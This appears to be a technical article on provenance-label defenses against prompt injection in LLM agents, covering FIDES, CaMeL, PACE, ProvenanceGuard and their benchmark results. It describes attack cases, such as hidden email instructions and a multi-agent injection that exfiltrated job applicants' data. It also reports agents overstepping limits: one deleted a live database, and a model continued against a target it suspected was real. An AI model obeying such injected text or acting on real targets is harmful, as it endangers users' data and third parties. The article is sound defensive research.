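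label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

When FIDES combines two inputs, it labels the result as trusted only if both inputs are trusted (integrity), and as readable only by people who may read both (confidentiality). If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of the two. FIDES can't detect which parts of the input a language model used, so it labels the output as if the model had used all of them.

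Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires a trusted decision. A message may contain private data only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

These rules alone would make an agent nearly useless. Once it had read one email, all its later decisions would be untrusted, so it couldn't send a message or make a payment. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results from the planner, the model that chooses actions. The planner receives only the name of a variable that holds the data. A second, "quarantined" model can read the contents but can't call tools.

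Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the latest three emails and send the summary to Bo. In simplified form, the planner makes three calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)                     -> #emails   (U)
query_llm("Summarize", input=#emails)     -> #summary  (U)
send_message(to="Bo", message=#summary)
```

The planner decided to send a message before any email could influence it, and the user supplied Bo's name, so the decision and the name are both trusted. The summary is untrusted, but the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. If one of the emails contains an instruction to write to a stranger, the planner never reads it, and the quarantined model has no way to carry it out. If the planner opens #emails itself, its context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks the call to send_message.

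Some tasks require the planner to know something about the contents. If the user wants a calendar event whenever an email proposes a meeting, the planner can ask the quarantined model to answer yes or no as to whether an email proposes one. An attacker can influence that answer, but one bit is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can let the planner use it. The quarantined model then extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

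This step stops an email from taking over the agent, but the email can still be misread. If it proposes a meeting on "05/06", the quarantined model has to choose between May 6 and June 5. FIDES gives the date the same label either way.

CaMeL, a similar system, has its planner write the whole plan in advance as a short program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter then runs the plan, stores extracted values as tagged variables and checks the policy at each tool call.

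### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. They used GPT-4o, an old model. The table gives the number of successful attacks and the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
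|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zeros leave out three attacks on FIDES that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successful. The researchers removed them after inspection, and describe such cases as attempts that the policy had in fact blocked, actions that it permitted, or attacks that only changed some text. The researchers had also labeled a field untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a company that installs FIDES won't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

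The policy was supposed to block many of the lost tasks. In several banking tasks, for instance, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Better models lose fewer of the other tasks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

One completed task shows that labels are a poor guide to whether an agent understood its data. The user asked the agent to change a password if there had been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. The agent never opened them, decided from the amount alone that one transaction was suspicious, and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

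*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison between FIDES and an ordinary agent is unfair. In practice, a person has to approve an ordinary agent's consequential actions, whereas FIDES needs approval only when a call fails the policy. The researchers, several of whom also developed FIDES, reran it on newer models and counted the tasks each agent finished without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and their new system, Prudentia, 59.1%.

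Prudentia gives the planner the labels and policies so it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes the label to trusted. If an email lists ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement is also a type assumption, and a user who only skimmed the email may be wrong about the tenth errand. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels don't protect against a model's misinterpretations.

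### Where labels get lost or spread too far

A label recording where data came from is useful only while it stays with the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent got the full records of job applicants from a database agent and had its quarantined model summarize them. It then sent the summary in a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, including an instruction that an attacker had hidden in the database, so it sent the applicants' details to an outside address. Every agent had followed its own rules, but the label was lost when the request passed from the coordinating agent to the notification agent.

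The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents in separate channels and keeps the labels. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. So the flaw was rare in the benchmark, although an attacker who knew about it could exploit it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

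Labels can also miss an influence that doesn't copy any data. Suppose a plan reads: if the supplier's email contains "approved", pay the invoice. The amount and the account both come from the user, so both are trusted, yet the supplier decides whether the payment happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that tags that follow only data are not enough for every plan. *SPA* (2026) deals with this by combining the labels of a call's inputs with the label of whatever led the program to that step:

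label(call) = label(condition) ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

The payment would then be untrusted because the condition was. This is safer, but it makes the opposite problem worse. When every output inherits every input's label, labels accumulate on data they no longer describe, and the policy blocks harmless actions. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and estimates which inputs influenced a model's output. It removed more of the surplus labels than most competing methods, and a policy like that of FIDES still blocked all 34 attacks in the test. But an estimate can be wrong, so it can't offer the cautious rule's guarantee.

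Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that develops security tools for agents, criticize the evidence for all of these defenses. Most were tested only against attacks that existed before the defense did. Twelve earlier defenses, which worked on or inside the model, had also looked strong on such tests, but most then failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

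They reran one system, Progent, which checks tool calls against rules about permitted actions instead of tracking labels. On a small open-weight model, it reduced successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack designed to deceive it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The security results are encouraging but limited, because they tried only one adaptive attack. They also note that every labeling system they surveyed is vague about who assigns the first label, and that one form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

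### Checking where each argument came from

Several systems from 2026 label the individual arguments of a tool call. The arguments need different degrees of trust. For example, an email's wording may come from a web page, but the recipient usually shouldn't.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives every value a tag with three parts: its sources O, its trust level τ and any checks B that it still has to pass. Combining two values combines their tags:

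merge = (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂)

When two values are combined, the result's tag keeps the sources and outstanding checks of both, but only the lower of their trust levels. Before the call runs, a monitor compares each argument's tag with that argument's requirements.

*ROPE* (2026) writes the requirements as rules about where a value comes from. Depending on the request, a value may have to appear in the request itself, in a source the user named, or in the user's records. A value can also be left unrestricted, like the wording of an email the user asked the agent to write. Such rules can catch some of the failures from earlier sections but not others.

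| Failure | Suitable rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents worked on incident INC_101 instead of INC_051 | The incident must appear in the request | Blocked |
| An agent deleted PocketOS's live database | The target of a deletion must appear in the request | Blocked, if the command had to pass the check |
| An agent refunds Ana 4500 dollars instead of 4500 cents | The amount must come from the shop's records | Allowed, because 4500 is in the records |
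| An agent e-mails the wrong Alex | The recipient must be in the company's directory | Allowed, because both people are |

Checking where a value came from is a good way to catch values that the agent invented or took from an unknown source. It is much less useful when the value is genuine but has the wrong unit or refers to the wrong thing.

Simple matching can also mislead, because a number may appear in the user's request for an unrelated reason. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) therefore reconstructs the facts that led to each argument and links each fact to a specific passage in the source. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) considers cases where a wrong value comes from trusted material without any attack, such as an old address in the user's own files. It requires both an acceptable origin and evidence that the user meant the value to be used.

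*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a record of where values came from with permissions that the system derives only from the user's request. Nothing the agent reads later can widen those permissions. Across eight benchmarks, PACE allowed the fewest successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the fewest in another 14, while completing at most three percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. However, the tested version can restore or repair a call after blocking it, so it lacks some of the formal guarantees proved for a stricter version.

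ProvenanceGuard addresses mistakes instead of attacks. Before an action that changes something, it uses a language model to check whether the tool suits the task, whether each argument follows from the request or an earlier result, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation. An argument can be calculated from its source instead of copied, so if a tenant owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 passes the second check.

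The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a model whether an action matched the user's intention. In a benchmark consisting mainly of vague requests, ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1% of the wrong actions, averaged over 11 models, compared with 44.3% for the simple question. In another, where agents more often chose the wrong tool or argument, it missed 18.7%, compared with 32.4%. It also interrupted fewer successful tasks there, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. Vague requests are evidently easier to recognize than wrong arguments. ProvenanceGuard also relies on the agent's own plan, so if the plan is wrong, it may approve an action that fits it.

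### When the trusted source is wrong

Most of these defenses assume that the developer and the user can be trusted. They protect an agent from strangers, but in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the evaluator's own prompts falsely stated that there was no internet access.

With its default settings, FIDES would have labeled that statement trusted and the outside websites untrusted, even though the websites' security certificates were genuine and showed that the internet was real. An agent that used these labels to decide what to believe would have chosen the false statement over the true evidence.

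The labels would still have been right about authority. An evaluator has the authority to decide what the agent may do, but that doesn't make the evaluator's claims about the network true. The agent mainly needs to know who gave an instruction, but to judge a claim about the environment, it also needs to know how the speaker found out.

PROV could link a claim to the activity that produced it. The claim "No internet access" might come from a connection test at 9:00 that morning, from a configuration file, or from a sentence that someone copied from an earlier exercise. Only the connection test would be direct evidence about the network.

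Agents that simply gave more weight to evidence and less to their prompts would be more vulnerable to prompt injection, because a stranger can fake evidence on a web page. A safer rule is that untrusted evidence may make an agent more cautious but never less. The agent should stop and ask if a website suggests that a supposedly simulated target is real, but ignore any suggestion from a website that a real target is simulated. An attacker could then waste the agent's time but not obtain permission for anything. The model would still have to follow the rule, though, and Mythos 5 often carried on after acknowledging that its target might be real.

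The evaluator is in a better position than the agent to check for an outside connection. Before a test begins, a program inside the environment can try to reach several outside addresses and cancel the test if any of them responds. Even if none responds, another route may be open, so the network should also block and log every outgoing connection that the exercise doesn't need. The program should repeat its check during the test, because settings can change and the runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

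A record of each check would also help afterward. In July, Anthropic searched the transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. It missed a set in which models also turned out to have access, and in August it found the fourth incident there. A later, much wider search for signs of a connection, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then had to review. With a verified record of the network settings for every run, Anthropic could have looked up which runs were connected.

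Telling the model the result of a check may not be enough. A plain statement that the host was live changed what Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's experiment, but similar facts didn't stop it in AISI's. So the result should also go to the software that can cut the connection.
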